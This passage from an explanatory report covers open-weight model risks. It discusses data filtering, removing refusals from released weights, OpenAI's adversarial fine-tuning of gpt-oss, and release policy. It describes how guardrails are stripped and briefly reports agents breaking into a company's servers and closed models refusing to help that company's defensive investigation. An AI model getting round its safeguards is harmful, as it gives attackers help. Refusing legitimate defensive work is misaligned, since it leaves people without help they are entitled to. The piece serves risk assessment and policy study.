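Filtering has the best chance of working on weapons information, though mainly for specialised weapons. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing experiments that removing a whole field of science or engineering works better than removing a narrow topic. Facts about ordinary guns and explosives are also scattered through texts on hunting, mining, history and school chemistry, so a developer would have to remove a great deal of useful material to get rid of them. But the facts that are hardest to filter out are usually the easiest to look up, so a model provides less uplift by repeating them.

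Removing material from the training data can do much less about criminal plans. A model that can organise a wedding or a delivery route can already put tasks in order, estimate how long they take and anticipate problems. The facts that turn these skills into an attack plan, such as when a building is busy, mostly come from the user or from a current web page. A developer could remove accounts of past attacks, but the model would still be able to plan, and it would be less useful to historians.

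Propaganda is probably the hardest of the three to filter out of training data, because a model can learn to persuade from advertisements, sermons, election speeches and charity appeals. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, from propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which don't depend on such knowledge. They cite two other studies from 2025 in which researchers filtered out toxic text and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model needs training on harmful text to recognise it.

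Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers remove known terrorist content from training data. A model trained without this content might not learn a movement's slogans and references, which would make its imitations less convincing. It might also be worse at helping moderators identify the same material.

Training a model to resist alteration could in theory protect against all three kinds of output, because it protects the refusal itself, but at present it fails for all three. An altered model will therefore plan attacks and write propaganda about as well as its general ability allows.

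### The case for publishing anyway

Open weights have large benefits, and Tech Against Terrorism says it doesn't want them banned. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Small firms can build on a capable model without paying to train one, and speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can adapt it. Governments that will never build a leading model can run one under their own laws, without the risk that a foreign supplier will withdraw it.

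Open weights also make independent safety research possible. Yong and Bach needed a model's parameters to measure how excuses changed its internal state, and Yin and colleagues needed them to trace the refusal cliff to particular attention heads. Outsiders with only a chat window could have counted the harmful answers but couldn't have looked for the cause.

Removing guardrails has legitimate uses. Yacine Jernite, whose company hosts open models, told CBS News that "abliterated" shouldn't be equated with "harmful". When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's servers, advanced closed models treated the company's investigation of the break-in as an attack and refused to help, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead. The episode shows that refusals can hinder people who are defending themselves, though Jernite doesn't claim that the open-weight models had lost their guardrails.

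Supporters of open release also argue that a new model adds little danger if similar ones are already available. This argument is good for any single release but poor for a long series. If each new model scores 4 points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best open model before it, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the best open model's score will have risen by 40 points.

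### Testing the altered version

OpenAI considered the risk of guardrail removal before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

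Wallace and colleagues altered gpt-oss so that it refused nearly no unsafe requests but kept its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Overall, the altered model was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI considered below the High level. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss.

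In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given R1-0528 the same hostile training, so the real gap may be smaller.

This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because it measures what the model can do once its refusals are gone. But the test covered only biology and cybersecurity. It would also be of little use for propaganda. In 2021, GPT-3 could already write articles about as persuasive as those of professional propagandists, so withholding a new model now would do little to keep that ability from extremists.

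Hadley has written that he knows of no major open-weight release with a published removal test. OpenAI's study is at least close to one, although it didn't measure how difficult the removal was. His complaint may still hold for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta and Mistral. British and American government testers assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. They used the version on Moonshot's own service, so their results show little about an altered copy.

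Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI recommends stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models, because the developer can't add safeguards after release.

### Conditions on release

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how hard each model's guardrails are to remove, publish the results and withhold models that fail a common test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for releasing models in tiers, with testable safety criteria, and for withholding any model that can't meet them. It is hard to decide what should count as failing. If an altered version must still refuse to help with an attack, almost every current model would fail, including small ones that would give an attacker little useful help. OpenAI's standard, which is whether the altered version is dangerously capable, is more workable.

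Staged release would give outsiders time to do this testing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum from a company's internal use through hosted services to full public release. A developer could start with a hosted service, then give the weights to accredited researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. Casper and colleagues add that developers can watch for unexpected uses in the early stages and change their plans. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, though, and one accredited researcher could leak them before then.

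Other proposals apply to companies that host or sell models. According to The National, Tech Against Terrorism wants these companies to keep altered copies that fail an independent test out of search results, recommendations and app stores, and to verify the identity of anyone who asks for one. CBS News describes a stricter proposal, which would ban such models from public repositories.

Either rule would make altered models harder to find by accident, which could matter for a curious teenager. A determined group would look elsewhere or make its own copy. Such a rule could also affect many people who never meant to remove a model's refusals. Harmless training removed most of s1.1's refusals, and most of the models that Tech Against Terrorism ranked failed its test, so a mathematics tutor built on an open model might also fail. Jernite thinks that some of the organisation's recommendations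 could make the wider ecosystem less safe.

Inference providers, the companies that run open models for paying customers, may be better placed to help. They have their customers' account and payment details, and they can put classifiers around a model as its developer would. Hadley wants them to carry out proportionate checks on customers who run altered models at scale. This would restore some of the protection that a developer gives up when it publishes the weights, but would also raise the same privacy concerns as monitoring by OpenAI. The checks wouldn't cover people who run smaller models at home, which is feasible for at least some altered models, since Tech Against Terrorism ran one on a laptop.

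The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights, but it doesn't specifically require a guardrail-removal test. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up a review of new models before release, focused on cyber abilities, but developers don't have to take part.
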